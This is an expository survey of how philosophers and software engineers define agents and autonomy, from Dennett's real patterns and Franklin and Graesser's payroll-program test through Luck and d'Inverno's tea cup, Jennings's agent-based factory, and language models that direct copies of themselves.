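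An observer's practical need for mental descriptions of a system depends on how fast the observer can calculate. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick by considering an alien that could compute every physical cause, at least locally. The alien would have no practical need for the intentional stance, but Dennett held that it would still miss something real if it never adopted that stance. If he is right, learning more about a system need not make mental descriptions redundant.

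### Patterns that nobody has to notice

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to explain what the alien would miss. He starts with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, so listing nine stray dots takes about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the noise increases, and at 90 stray dots the list alone would take 900 bits, as many as the whole picture.

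Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The pattern exists before anyone finds it, though people may need luck, good eyesight or training to do so.

He then turns to the Game of Life, where a chess-playing computer could in principle be built from about ten trillion cells, filling a screen some three kilometres across. An observer could predict it perfectly from the physical stance by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps. From the design stance, they could track larger objects such as "gliders", groups of cells that travel across the grid. Or they could learn which configurations stand for which moves and ask what a good chess player would do next. This last method can go wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine,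 but it replaces trillions of calculations with some reasoning about chess.

The chess computer example is a good reply to the worry that a system loses its agency once people understand it. An engineer who learns how every glider in the computer works gains a second description of it, but can still bet successfully on its next move by thinking about chess, as can someone who knows nothing about gliders.

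If describing a system as an agent only has to capture a real pattern, the test for agency is much too easy to pass. A description of a light switch as a cooperative agent passes, because it is far shorter than a complete record of when current flowed. But a mechanical description is simpler still, which counts against the agent description. Wooldridge and Jennings's criterion requires this comparison between descriptions, which is less objective than the existence of the pattern. Orseau and colleagues later tried to make the comparison by calculation.

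Dennett explains why different people can reach different results from the comparison. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern to bet on a sequence of events and is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one and is wrong less often. Jones may still earn as much, because the simple pattern allows more bets. Brown and Jones could also use different patterns to interpret the same person, Ella, and disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Over the long run, both might be right about equally often. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then settle which of them had described Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice of pattern would be up to the observer.

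McCarthy expected that radically different sets of beliefs would rarely, if ever, fit the same system equally well. He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. If several sets did fit equally well, he argues, we would notice ambiguities about our own acquaintances that we could not resolve. This is reasonable evidence about people, whom we observe for years and can question, but weaker evidence about a machine that does only a few things, which resembles a short cryptogram. For example, McCarthy considers an alternative description of his thermostat, with one belief about the actual temperature and another about the desired one, and says it is not clear which description is better.

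### Calling every part an agent

In *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, Lind (2001) thinks that software designers should stop looking for a test for agency. He finds both the strong notion of agency and the weak one, with its four properties, too strict. Under his "very weak notion of agency", the designer decides which components are agents, regardless of their internal structure or how little they do.

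Lind rejects Shoham's verdict on very simple systems. If a designer treats every "intentional entity" in a system as an agent, however simple it is, the whole design follows one scheme and is therefore clearer. This also avoids disagreements between designers about whether some component is an agent, which in Lind's experience can be quite annoying.

Lind's approach removes the problem of the observer's knowledge, since a component does not stop being an agent when somebody understands it. Shoham considers what the agent description adds to our understanding of one light switch, while Lind considers what it adds to a design with many components. A description that is pointless for one component may still be worth having for the sake of uniformity. The drawback is that we can't infer anything about what a component can do from its being called an agent.

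Lind concludes from McCarthy that anything can be an agent, but McCarthy claimed less than that. Although McCarthy set no minimum level of complexity, he declined to ascribe beliefs to stones and doubted that cars had any.

### Who accepts which claim

These authors disagree about the three claims in the previous section. McCarthy and Dennett wrote mainly about beliefs and goals, so their entries below apply the claims to those.

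| | (a) Almost anything can be described as an agent | (b) The description is worth making only when it helps | (c) There is no further fact about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | No, because stones have no beliefs | Yes, but an unhelpful ascription can still be legitimate | Partly |
| Dennett | Only where there is a pattern to find | Yes | Partly |
| Shoham | Yes | Yes | Yes, for his own definition |
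| Wooldridge and Jennings | Yes, for the intentional stance | Yes, and it becomes their definition | Left open |
| Lind | Yes | Yes, for the design as a whole | Yes, in effect |

The proofs by Seel and by Rosenschein and Kaelbling support (a) but have no bearing on (c). Wooldridge and Jennings leave (c) open by quoting a student's thesis. It concludes that there may be more to an agent than beliefs and desires, but that cognitive science has no unified account of what that is.

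Dennett accepts (c) only for a choice between rival patterns that work equally well. He thinks it is a fact about the world whether any pattern exists. He therefore distinguishes interpreting other people's beliefs from astrology, since no one has become rich by betting on astrologers' patterns.

McCarthy illustrates his position with a story about two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil should have bent his knees, and the other says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. McCarthy argues that they can settle the matter without describing an alternative world in which the pupil bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing. He treats intentions and deliberate actions the same way. Questions about them can have definite answers within an approximate theory of how a machine works, but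 the concepts may seem to vanish if one tries to define them in terms of the complete physical state of the world.

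## Can a definition separate agents from ordinary programs?

McCarthy, Dennett and Shoham considered when it helps to describe a system as an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser of the University of Memphis instead looked for conditions for agency that only some programs meet. When they told people they worked on autonomous agents, they often heard that agents sound just like computer programs.

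Their test case is a payroll program, which calculates what a firm owes its employees. They assume this is an ordinary program and check whether other people's definitions of an agent exclude it.

### The payroll program and earlier definitions

Franklin and Graesser compare ten definitions of "agent" and suspect that each grew out of the examples its author had in mind. Russell and Norvig's definition covers every program. Even a payroll program qualifies, because reading time sheets can count as sensing and printing pay slips as acting. Excluding it requires a narrower meaning of "environment", "sensing" or "acting".

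Pattie Maes, who built the mail clerk with Kozierok, narrows the definition by requiring the agent's environment to be complex and dynamic. Her agents act autonomously in that environment to achieve goals that their designers set. Franklin and Graesser are not sure that this excludes the payroll program. It may well not, since large firms hire and lose people all the time, tax rules change, and paying everyone correctly is a goal.

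An IBM white paper defines intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program with "some degree of independence", using some knowledge of what the user wants. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program could fit this definition, and what would follow if it started itself on a certain day of the month, but they leave both questions open. They have a similar doubt about the weak notion of agency, since a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language might count as having social ability.

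Two other definitions easily exclude the payroll program. Michael Coen defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. Jose Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world. But Coen's definition seems to rule out almost all standard programs, and Brustoloni's rules out all software, including the mail clerk. None of the definitions, broad or narrow, clearly excludes the payroll program without also excluding much that other researchers wanted to call agents.

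### Six conditions

Franklin and Graesser noticed that people use "agent" both for someone who acts and for someone who acts in place of another with permission. Anyone who acts for another has to act, so they set out to define the simpler notion. They looked for what people, most animals, some mobile robots, software agents and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research have in common. By their definition, an autonomous agent:

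- lies within an environment and is part of it
- senses that environment
- acts on it
- does so over time
- pursues "its own agenda"
- acts in ways that affect what it will sense later

An agent's agenda can come from evolution, as an animal's drives do, or from a designer. Franklin and Graesser add that nobody else should have to supply the agent's input or interpret its output.

The condition about later sensing is the most unusual. It can be stated in Wooldridge's notation, where *see* maps states of the environment to percepts and *env* gives the states that could follow an action. In the simplest case, there must be a state $s$ and two actions $a$ and $b$ for which

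$$\{\textit{see}(s') : s' \in \textit{env}(s,a)\} \neq \{\textit{see}(s') : s' \in \textit{env}(s,b)\}.$$

The condition is that what the system does now affects what it may perceive next. A thermostat meets it because turning on the heating warms the room, and the thermostat then senses the higher temperature. The payroll program normally fails it because the pay slips it prints this month don't affect the time sheets it reads next month. Franklin and Graesser say the program also fails the condition of acting over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. They think most ordinary programs fail at least one of these two conditions, however one defines the environment.

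Both reasons for excluding the payroll program can be challenged. Some payroll programs calculate tax on the year's earnings so far, so part of their output this month becomes input next month. Such a program could also start itself on a set day, without anyone running it. It would still be dormant for most of the month, but a mail program that checks for messages every ten minutes is also dormant most of the time. The definition does not specify how long a program can stay dormant and still act "over time".

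Other researchers have called programs of this kind agents. In *Agent Software*, Jennings says an agent must have all four properties of the weak notion, but his simplest class, "gopher" agents, includes a program that reminds him of a lecture every Monday at 2:00. This program does not seem to take the initiative or decide when to interact with anyone, so it seems to fail his conditions. It probably fails Franklin and Graesser's too, because reminding Jennings of his lecture does not change what the program later reads from the clock.

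Franklin and Graesser use two spell checkers to show that a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that watches the user type and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be. Both do the same job, perhaps with the same dictionary. The main difference is that the second runs continuously. Even a checker that runs only on request can affect its own later input, because it changes a text that it may read again.

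The thermostat meets all six conditions, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". Franklin and Graesser accept that this makes it an agent, as they do for a bacterium, and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. Russell and Norvig's clock does not qualify because it senses nothing.

Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only *with respect to* some environment, so a robot that has only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. As they read Russell and Norvig, a system is an agent if there is some environment in which one can view it as sensing and acting. By that definition, the robot would still be an agent in the dark.

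### A definition that its authors expected to fail

Franklin and Graesser write that they normally avoid arguments about how people should use a word, and they approvingly quote Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is meant as a tool for analysing systems. They think only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, and only because such concepts have no content. They therefore expect their own definition to "fail around the edges". Yet they also say that it clearly distinguishes software agents from other programs, and conclude that it has succeeded.

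These statements are mostly compatible. A definition can sort the clear cases reliably while leaving others, such as the payroll program that calls itself, in doubt. But Franklin and Graesser's distinction depends less on the observer than Russell and Norvig's. Once somebody has specified the environment, it is largely a question of fact whether a system senses it, keeps running and affects its own later input. The robot in the dark, for example, receives no visual input, whether or not anyone finds it helpful to call the robot an agent.

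Franklin and Graesser still choose these conditions over others because they are useful. They consider a group of scheduling programs that come together to arrange a meeting for their users and then disperse. They say the group is not an agent because it does not persist. Somebody could argue that all such programs at one site form a single agent, though this would considerably stretch what it means to sense, act and have an agenda. Franklin and Graesser again appeal to Russell and Norvig and say that the issue is what helps people communicate about agents, not what is true or false.

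Franklin and Graesser also admit that their definition covers too many things to be useful on its own. They meant it as a starting point for classification, and compare it to how mathematicians define a very general kind of space and then add properties to pick out the spaces they want to prove theorems about. Every agent in their sense is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. Researchers can then add that an agent communicates, learns, moves between machines, acts without a script or has a believable personality. These five optional properties allow up to $2^5 = 32$ classes. Researchers can name a class by its properties, such as "mobile, learning agent", and expect colleagues to know roughly what that means. Franklin and Graesser also sketch a family tree like a biologist's, in which computer viruses are one class of software agent.

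### Whose agenda?

Petrie pointed out in the same volume that the definition does not explain autonomy, although autonomy is a key part of it. Luck and d'Inverno report this objection in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*. The phrase "its own agenda" does not supply the explanation, because Franklin and Graesser let a designer provide the agenda. The payroll program's designer also gave it an agenda, which is to pay everybody correctly, so this condition does little to exclude the program.

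A stricter definition could require a system to actually have goals. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, explain why it is hard to say which systems do. They call anything that helps explain a change in a system a broad agent, which includes glaciers, forest fires and molecules. Narrow agents are those that can actually direct their actions at a goal. A forest fire behaves as if it wanted to consume everything around it, so identifying narrow agents requires a way to tell real purposes from apparent ones.

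Barnard and Simon consider two ways to decide which systems count as agents. Modelers could simply decide which systems have purposes, but they would probably leave out some that do. Or they could count every action that seems purposive, but this would probably include too much. Barnard and Simon still want to say that a football player is an agent in a way that a glacier is not, although both can uproot a young tree. They conclude that one can explain the distinction and give examples, but cannot define narrow agents in a way that reliably includes all of them and nothing else.

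They then propose that a system genuinely pursues a goal only if it can represent that goal. This fits people well, but it excludes some of Franklin and Graesser's agents. Barnard and Simon treat an organism's biological goals, such as reproduction, as merely apparent, like a river's apparent goal of reaching the sea. A bacterium presumably has no other goals, so it would not be a narrow agent.

### When a cup becomes an agent

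Luck and d'Inverno (1995) avoid this difficulty in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* by not requiring an agent to have goals of its own. They concentrate on the sense of "agent" that Franklin and Graesser set aside, someone who acts for another. They define an agent as an object that serves a purpose, either its own or somebody else's.

They state their definitions in Z, a language for specifying software that builds on set theory. Their 1995 paper distinguishes objects, agents and autonomous agents, and Luck and d'Inverno later put a more general level, entities, before these. Each level keeps everything from the one before and adds a set that must not be empty. Their examples are a tea cup and a robot in a car factory:

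| Level | What it adds | Tea cup | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Attributes, or perceivable features | Stable, hard | Red, large, heavy |
| Object | Capabilities, or actions it can perform | Support, store | Lift, carry, hold |
| Agent | Goals, or states of affairs to achieve | Store tea | Fix tyres, charge |
| Autonomous agent | Motivations, from which it generates goals | None | Achievement, hunger |

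Luck and d'Inverno call agency "transient" because an object is an agent only while it serves somebody's purpose. A cup sitting unused on a table is just an object. If somebody fills it with tea, it becomes that person's agent for storing tea. If they turn it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes a different agent, with the goal of holding the papers down. When nobody is using it, it is just an object again. Similarly, a rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs.

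The cup perceives nothing, and Luck and d'Inverno do not suggest that it literally has a goal, only that it satisfies one. An onlooker may be mistaken about whether it does. Suppose a customer in a café has a half-full cup of tea on the table. A waiter who thinks the customer is still drinking will regard the cup as an agent and leave it there, while one who thinks the customer has finished will regard it as an object and may clear it away. Either waiter can be wrong, because whether the customer still wants the tea is a matter of fact, though the fact is about the customer rather than the cup.

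How to model the cup or the robot is a separate choice. Luck and d'Inverno explain that someone interested only in the robot's colour can treat it as an entity, which takes less effort, while someone who wants it to perform a task has to model it as an agent with goals. This is close to the tool view. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe also define an agent as something that "can be viewed as satisfying a goal".

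Ordinary programs count as agents on this account because their designers wrote them to satisfy goals. That includes the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser's robot in the dark would also be an agent if somebody used it to hold a door open. Yet a robot with electrical power and no goal is only an object, since it can do no better than move at random. (If its random movements entertain somebody, it is an agent again.)

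If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno need some agents that generate goals themselves. They call these agents autonomous and say their goals come from *motivations*, which are desires or preferences that do not describe a particular state of affairs. For example, greed may lead somebody to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. The factory robot normally generates goals to fit tyres, but when its power runs low it may generate a goal to recharge instead. Unlike an ordinary program, a programmer is autonomous in this sense.

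Luck and d'Inverno insist that autonomy does not come in degrees or depend on context. But they concede in a footnote to a later paper that the distinction between goals and motivations depends on how somebody models the environment. "Having more money than anyone else" can be a goal if the model can represent it as a state of affairs, and otherwise it is a motivation. The formal definition also requires only that the set of motivations is not empty, so it is precise only after somebody has decided what to call a motivation. One could give a thermostat a motivation called "comfort", which generates the goal of warming the room whenever the temperature drops, and the thermostat would seem to be autonomous.

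### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, argues in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation, so it is a mistake to look for it in the agent alone. Wooldridge and Jennings cite this work for the autonomy condition in their weak notion of agency, though they state the condition as a property of the system.

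Castelfranchi gives a fuller account of autonomy in a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012). In this account, a statement about autonomy has the form "$x$ is autonomous from $y$ with respect to $z$." If $y$ is the physical environment, autonomy means that $x$ does more than respond automatically to stimuli. But $y$ may also be a person or another agent that could influence, control or exploit $x$. The third term, $z$, may be a skill, a resource, planning, or permission to act.

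If the mail clerk's user sets a low "do-it" threshold for filing messages and a very high one for deleting them, for example, the program is fairly autonomous from the user in filing but not in deletion. Castelfranchi also mentions autonomy in believing, which means having independent sources of information. The mail clerk has little of this, since it learns what to do by watching its user. It has no *goal autonomy*, Castelfranchi's term for following one's own motives rather than executing orders with some freedom about when and how.

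Help from others can also make an agent more autonomous. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, hold that an agent is autonomous or dependent with respect to a particular goal and a resource needed to achieve that goal. An organisation can restrict an agent, but it can also provide resources the agent would otherwise have to get from someone else.

Castelfranchi's account has less clear implications for the thermostat. In lecture slides, Castelfranchi (2011) finds little of interest in the agency of mere causes such as rain or cold. He also contrasts internal goals, which he describes as "set-points", with functions that a system's behaviour happens to serve. A thermostat literally has a set-point, but everything it does is an automatic response to the temperature, so it has little autonomy from its physical environment.

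Luck and colleagues still prefer an absolute notion of autonomy because they think many researchers use "autonomy" to mean independence, which does come in degrees. Barber and Martin, for example, measure an agent's autonomy by its share in making a decision. An agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, less as more agents share the decision, and none if it only follows commands. Luck and colleagues object that depending on others for help with a goal does not make an agent less autonomous. For example, a householder who hires a plumber has still chosen to have the pipe repaired.

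This objection challenges Castelfranchi less than it may seem to. He treats goal autonomy as one of several kinds of autonomy, whereas Luck and colleagues use "autonomy" only for goal autonomy and cite his notion of it as close to their own. They also concede that independence is a useful practical substitute for autonomy, and that they are ignoring the possibility that agents can generate their own goals to different degrees.

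### Lines drawn for different purposes

The payroll program is an agent under Luck and d'Inverno's definition but not under Franklin and Graesser's. The two pairs agree on what the program does, but they use the word "agent" for different purposes.

Franklin and Graesser wanted researchers to be able to name classes of agent without misunderstanding each other. Their distinction also has some engineering value, because mistakes can spread when a system's actions change its later input. If the payroll program misreads one time sheet, it prints one wrong pay slip, but a thermostat that reads two degrees too low keeps the whole room too warm. But that is a reason to check any system for this feedback, whether or not it is called an agent.

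Luck and d'Inverno wanted to specify how the parts of a multi-agent system relate to each other, which requires knowing which parts have goals, where those goals come from and which parts could refuse them. They use "cooperation" only when everyone involved is autonomous and could resist. A person who uses a computer terminal therefore *engages* it, whereas a secretary *cooperates* with their employer, because the secretary can withdraw help at any point. This distinction holds even though a cup can also be an agent.

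Luck and d'Inverno's broad definition is less helpful for preventing misuse of the word "agent". They report that Wooldridge replied to Franklin and Graesser that only systems that merit the label should have it, or it would become meaningless. Franklin and Graesser's conditions at least exclude most ordinary programs, but under Luck and d'Inverno's definition any program that serves somebody's purpose is an agent, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a payroll program as one. Castelfranchi's account suggests that a buyer should instead ask, for example, whether the program can start a payment run by itself and which payments it can make without anyone's approval.

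## What do designers gain by treating a component as an agent, and where do they draw its edge?

Software designers have to decide whether one component should obey another, like the computer terminal in Luck and d'Inverno's example, or be able to refuse, like the secretary in theirs. Agents are useful partly because they can refuse each other's requests, which is also one of the main reasons they are hard to manage.

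### Programming with beliefs and commitments

McCarthy and Dennett used beliefs and goals to describe existing systems, while Shoham used beliefs and commitments to design new ones. He presented his method, agent-oriented programming, as a specialisation of object-oriented programming.

In object-oriented programming, the programmer decides what data an object holds and what its messages to other objects mean. Shoham restricts both choices for agents. An agent's state consists of components such as beliefs, commitments and capabilities. Its messages belong to types such as informing, requesting, offering, promising and declining, which he took from speech act theory in the philosophy of language. He also requires agents to be consistent and to commit only to what they believe they can do.

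In one of his scenarios, a welding robot called Calvin promises to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to do some painting, and it refuses because it does not know how to paint. Later she asks it to weld four more cars that day, and it refuses again because it still owes Alfred six. Alfred won't release Calvin from its promise, so Brenda appeals to the plant's coordinating program, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows.

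Brenda doesn't need to know the robot's schedule or abilities, because Calvin checks each request against both. If Calvin were an ordinary object, her request would run as soon as it arrived, so someone else would have to check it first. But Brenda does need a plan for when Calvin refuses a request.

Calvin never refuses out of a preference for doing something else. Shoham deliberately left motivation out of his theory and thought neither agenthood nor agent-oriented programming required agents to act in their own interests. Luck and d'Inverno's definition would make Calvin an agent but not an autonomous one.

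AGENT-0, the first language Shoham designed for this purpose, was much simpler than the scenario. The programmer writes rules for accepting commitments. At regular intervals, the agent reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out any commitments that are due. In Shoham's sample program, the agent is an airline clerk that confirms a reservation by committing to issue a boarding pass an hour before the flight. The clerk commits if a passenger requests it, the clerk believes the flight has seats left, and the passenger has no other flight at the same time.

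When a passenger named Smith asks for a flight that is full, the clerk makes no commitment and doesn't reply. Smith learns that the request failed only by asking whether the clerk has made a commitment. AGENT-0 has no message for declining, so its agents decline requests by ignoring them. They accept any fact that another agent sends them and drop any belief that contradicts it, which is why Shoham calls them "completely gullible". In Castelfranchi's terms, they have some autonomy over their actions but little over their beliefs.

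A designer could get much of this without agents. Jennings (2000) notes in *On agent-based software engineering* that objects in languages such as Eiffel can check that certain conditions hold before running a procedure. A programmer could therefore write a reservation object that does nothing when a flight is full, and Smith could not tell it from Shoham's clerk. *Objects and Agents* (2001), an ADTmag article for software developers, leaves readers to decide how much agents differ from objects, and recommends thinking in terms of agents as a useful perspective either way.

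Shoham did not want designers to use his method for everything. He thought it would be ridiculous to make every designer of a robot arm add beliefs to the differential equations. He hoped people could eventually add a mental description to an existing device, such as a camera, but he expected this to be difficult because it is unclear whether the camera's beliefs would be in the state of one component or in a complicated sequence of changes. He thought it more promising for a person to settle part of the question first, for example by stipulating what the camera believes when its light meter shows a certain value.

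### A factory without a master schedule

Jennings argues that agents suit complex systems because they help with three standard ways of managing complexity. Designers can divide a problem into parts (decomposition), work with a model that leaves out some details (abstraction), and specify how the parts relate (organisation).

His main example is a factory that makes goods to individual order, such as cars. Parts pass through machines that work on them or join them together, and some operations fail and have to be repeated. The standard approach is to schedule the whole plant in advance, typically for one day. The plant rarely keeps to the schedule, because machines break down and jobs overrun. The plant controller then has to draw up a new schedule or use the old one as a rough guide.

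In the agent-based version, each part has an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the line after undergoing a certain set of operations. Each machine also has an agent, which tries to maximise the machine's throughput by deciding which parts to accept and in what order. The two kinds of agent negotiate. If several parts have to be joined, their agents try to get them to the joining machine at the same time, and if one part is late, its agent tells the others and they arrange a new time.

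*Decomposition* into agents places each decision with the component that has the relevant information, and designers do not have to anticipate every interaction. The *abstraction* is also familiar, because people already describe complex systems in terms of components that cooperate and negotiate. On *organisation*, Jennings points out that the agents keep an explicit record of which parts belong together. Once parts have been joined, machines further down the production line can treat them as a single unit. If a machine ruins one part, the agents for the others negotiate to find a replacement.

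Jennings reports that several organisations had deployed systems like this and achieved higher throughput and greater robustness to failure, but he gives no figures. He acknowledges that there were no quantitative data showing that agent-based development was better than other methods, and adds that other contemporary methods lacked such data too.

The factory example also combines two changes. The plant replaces a fixed central schedule with decisions made on the spot, and its designers call the components that make those decisions "agents". The higher throughput probably comes from the change in scheduling, which a programmer could have made without using the word. Thinking in terms of agents may still have made such a system easier to design, but throughput figures don't measure ease of design.

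According to Jennings, the main drawbacks of agents come from the same flexibility as their benefits. Agents decide while the system is running whom to approach and whether to agree, so designers cannot predict the pattern or the outcome of their interactions. Designers may also be unable to predict the whole system's behaviour from that of its parts. They can reduce these problems by giving the agents a rigid organisation or negotiation rules that people can analyse in advance, but this makes the agents less flexible.

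### Too many agents, or too few

Two years earlier, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (1998), had listed mistakes they had observed during a decade of building multi-agent systems. One is "You see agents everywhere". In pure object-oriented languages, everything is an object, and newcomers tend to assume that everything in a multi-agent system should likewise be an agent, so they end up with agents for addition and subtraction.

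Programs in the actor model, whose units closely resemble agents, can divide work too finely. In a textbook example, computing $n!$ takes $n$ actors, so computing $10!$ creates ten actors for a few multiplications. Managing the actors and passing messages between them soon outweighs any benefit. Wooldridge and Jennings recommend that each agent do a substantial, coherent piece of work. Lind's proposal to treat every intentional entity as an agent could easily lead to this problem, unless designers apply it only to the design and not to the running program.

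Agents also become harder to manage as their number grows. In a system of $n$ agents, the number of pairs that might communicate is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is 45 for ten agents. If nine of the agents talk only to the tenth, there are just nine channels. Wooldridge and Jennings warn that the behaviour of a system with more than about ten agents can become too complex to manage, and that often the only way to find out what it will do is to run it repeatedly. But having too few agents is also a mistake. They compare a system in which one or two agents do everything to an object-oriented program that puts all its functions into a single class.

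They advise designers to prefer a conventional solution whenever it seems likely to be as good as an agent-based one, because engineers will understand it better. They also write that there was no evidence that any existing agent system would have been harder to build by other means, and they call the evidence that agents improve software development "purely anecdotal". They still expected agents to prove useful as an abstraction for managing complexity, as procedures and objects had.

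In *Making a Strong Business Case for Multiagent Technology*, Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006) reported that belief-desire-intention software raised developers' productivity by an average of 350% in timed comparisons on business applications, and by more than 500% for writing Java code alone. All three worked for Agentis, which sold such software, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The developers also used the agent software as part of a larger platform for business applications, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from designing with agents.

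### Components that are better as tools

Andrea Omicini, Alessandro Ricci and Mirko Viroli of the University of Bologna proposed *agents and artifacts*, an approach in which designers model some components as non-agents. Agents pursue goals and decide what to do. Artifacts, such as a shared blackboard or a task list, have a function but no goals, and agents use them instead of negotiating with them.

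Jennings's factory might have a board that shows which machines are free. If the designer made the board an agent, every part agent would need a way to ask it for information and a plan for what to do if it refused. If the board were an artifact, it would just display the information. The designer would give up flexibility that a noticeboard doesn't need, but the board's behaviour would be easy to predict.

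In the Bologna approach, a component that exists only for others to use is an artifact rather than an agent. This is almost the reverse of Luck and d'Inverno's account, in which a cup becomes an agent when somebody uses it to store tea. Omicini and his colleagues wanted to separate the components that make decisions from those that do not. *From Objects to Agents*, another paper from Bologna, also treats agents as a tool for programmers, presenting them as a general-purpose way to structure software and not only as a technique for building systems that behave intelligently.

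A designer can also change which category a component belongs to. Jennings describes how to include an old program in a multi-agent system by writing a layer of software around it. The layer translates agents' requests into commands the program can carry out, and the program's own requests into messages to agents. To the rest of the system, the program and its layer look like any other agent, even though the program works exactly as before. The designer can draw the agent's edge around both, or around the layer alone and treat the old program as something the agent uses.

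### One file-maintenance agent or four

The same question arises about the parts of a single program. Franklin and two colleagues built a program called Sumpy to look after the files on a Unix computer. It has four layers. Wanderer moves around the file system, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up copies them, and Sleepy puts the program to sleep when the computer is busy.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser conclude that Sumpy is both a single agent and a multi-agent system. Each of its layers can use Unix commands to sense its environment, for example by listing files, and to act, for example by moving to a different directory. Each layer also has a simple agenda of its own, runs continuously and affects what it will sense next. Each therefore meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions for being an agent, as does Sumpy as a whole.

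Not every program can be divided into several agents. Franklin and Graesser contrast Sumpy with programs in which only the lowest layer senses and only the highest layer acts. No layer of such a program is likely to meet the conditions by itself, so there is probably just one agent. An observer can count Sumpy as one agent or four only because of how its programmers built it.

One objection to counting four agents is that the layers sometimes suppress each other's actions. If Compressor can stop Wanderer from moving, Wanderer may not be autonomous. Franklin and Graesser reply that a person in jail or in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous, because any environment limits what an agent can do. This reply treats Compressor as part of Wanderer's environment, which is consistent with there being four agents. If Sumpy is a single agent, however, the suppression happens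 inside it and doesn't limit any agent's autonomy.

The more useful description depends on the question. A system administrator deciding whether to install Sumpy probably needs to know only that it compresses and backs up files when the computer isn't busy. A programmer who wants to know why it left a large file uncompressed would do better to think of four agents, because Sleepy may have intervened before Compressor reached the file.

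Jennings points out that in complex systems, interactions within a subsystem are usually at least ten times as frequent as those between subsystems, and more predictable. This suggests drawing an agent's edge where there is little interaction. Jennings also says that the choice of basic components is "relatively arbitrary" and depends on the observer's aims. These claims are compatible because a large system usually contains subsystems within subsystems. Several edges may therefore be reasonable based on the amount of interaction, and the observer's purpose determines which of them to use.

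When several agents form a larger one, a designer also has to decide what the larger agent believes. Shoham suggests that a group could have the beliefs that are common to all its members. If $B_i$ is the set of member $i$'s beliefs and $B_G$ the set of the group's beliefs, then

$$B_G \subseteq B_i \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

Under this definition, a group can never believe anything that one of its members doesn't. For example, if only one of three airline clerks believes that a flight is full, the group does not believe it. The definition suits a group that has to act on shared assumptions, but it would poorly describe a team whose members combine their different knowledge.

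In *Social Conceptions of Knowledge and Action* (1991), the distributed AI researcher Les Gasser argued that the field should start from social interaction, not from individual agents, which he regarded as products of social organisation. Jennings's factory partly illustrates this. A half-built car negotiates as a unit only because the agents for its parts have formed a team, and the edge of that unit changes each time the car gains a part. But a designer had already given every part an agent, so the example supports Gasser's view better for the larger units than for agents in general.

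### A language model that directs copies of itself

The question of Sumpy's edge also arises in some current AI systems. One language model receives a task and divides it among several copies of itself, which may search for information, write code or check each other's work. The copies receive different instructions and information. In Wooldridge's notation, copies with the same tools have the same function from percept sequences to actions but have received different percept sequences. His definition does not specify whether that makes them one agent or several.

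Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, count each language model with access to tools as an agent, and also attribute agency to the whole system of agents. They consider tools to have no agency because an agent has to invoke them explicitly, which makes tools similar to the Bologna group's artifacts. But a designer could reasonably call a tool that contains a language model either a tool or an agent.

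Miehling and colleagues define *functional agency* by three conditions. A system must use information from its environment to act towards an objective. It must represent how its actions relate to outcomes. When that relationship changes, it must adapt so that it still reaches the objective at least as well as before. Systems can meet these conditions to different degrees. A robotic gripper, for example, can learn to compensate when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. The definition excludes a thermostat, which has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt, whereas Franklin and Graesser counted it as an agent.

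Their main claim is that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its components do not. Suppose a copy of a language model can search only one database, and the database goes offline. That copy can only report an error, but the copy that directs it can send the question to another copy with a different source. The system has adapted, although the copy that met the problem has not.

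One could object that the directing copy did all the adapting here, so we need not ascribe agency to the whole. Miehling and colleagues also describe ways agency might come from the interaction itself. People in groups can learn how confident to be by comparing their confidence with others', and agents that exchange estimates of their own uncertainty might do the same. This proposal is based on research about people, not measurements of AI systems, and Miehling and colleagues stress that such abilities would not appear automatically.

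They also give an example that depends more directly on where one draws the edge. In a system of two agents, one breaks down a task and gives part of it to the other. Each agent can choose *how* to pursue a goal it has been given. According to Miehling and colleagues, the pair also has some autonomy over *which* goals to pursue, because one member sets a goal for the other.

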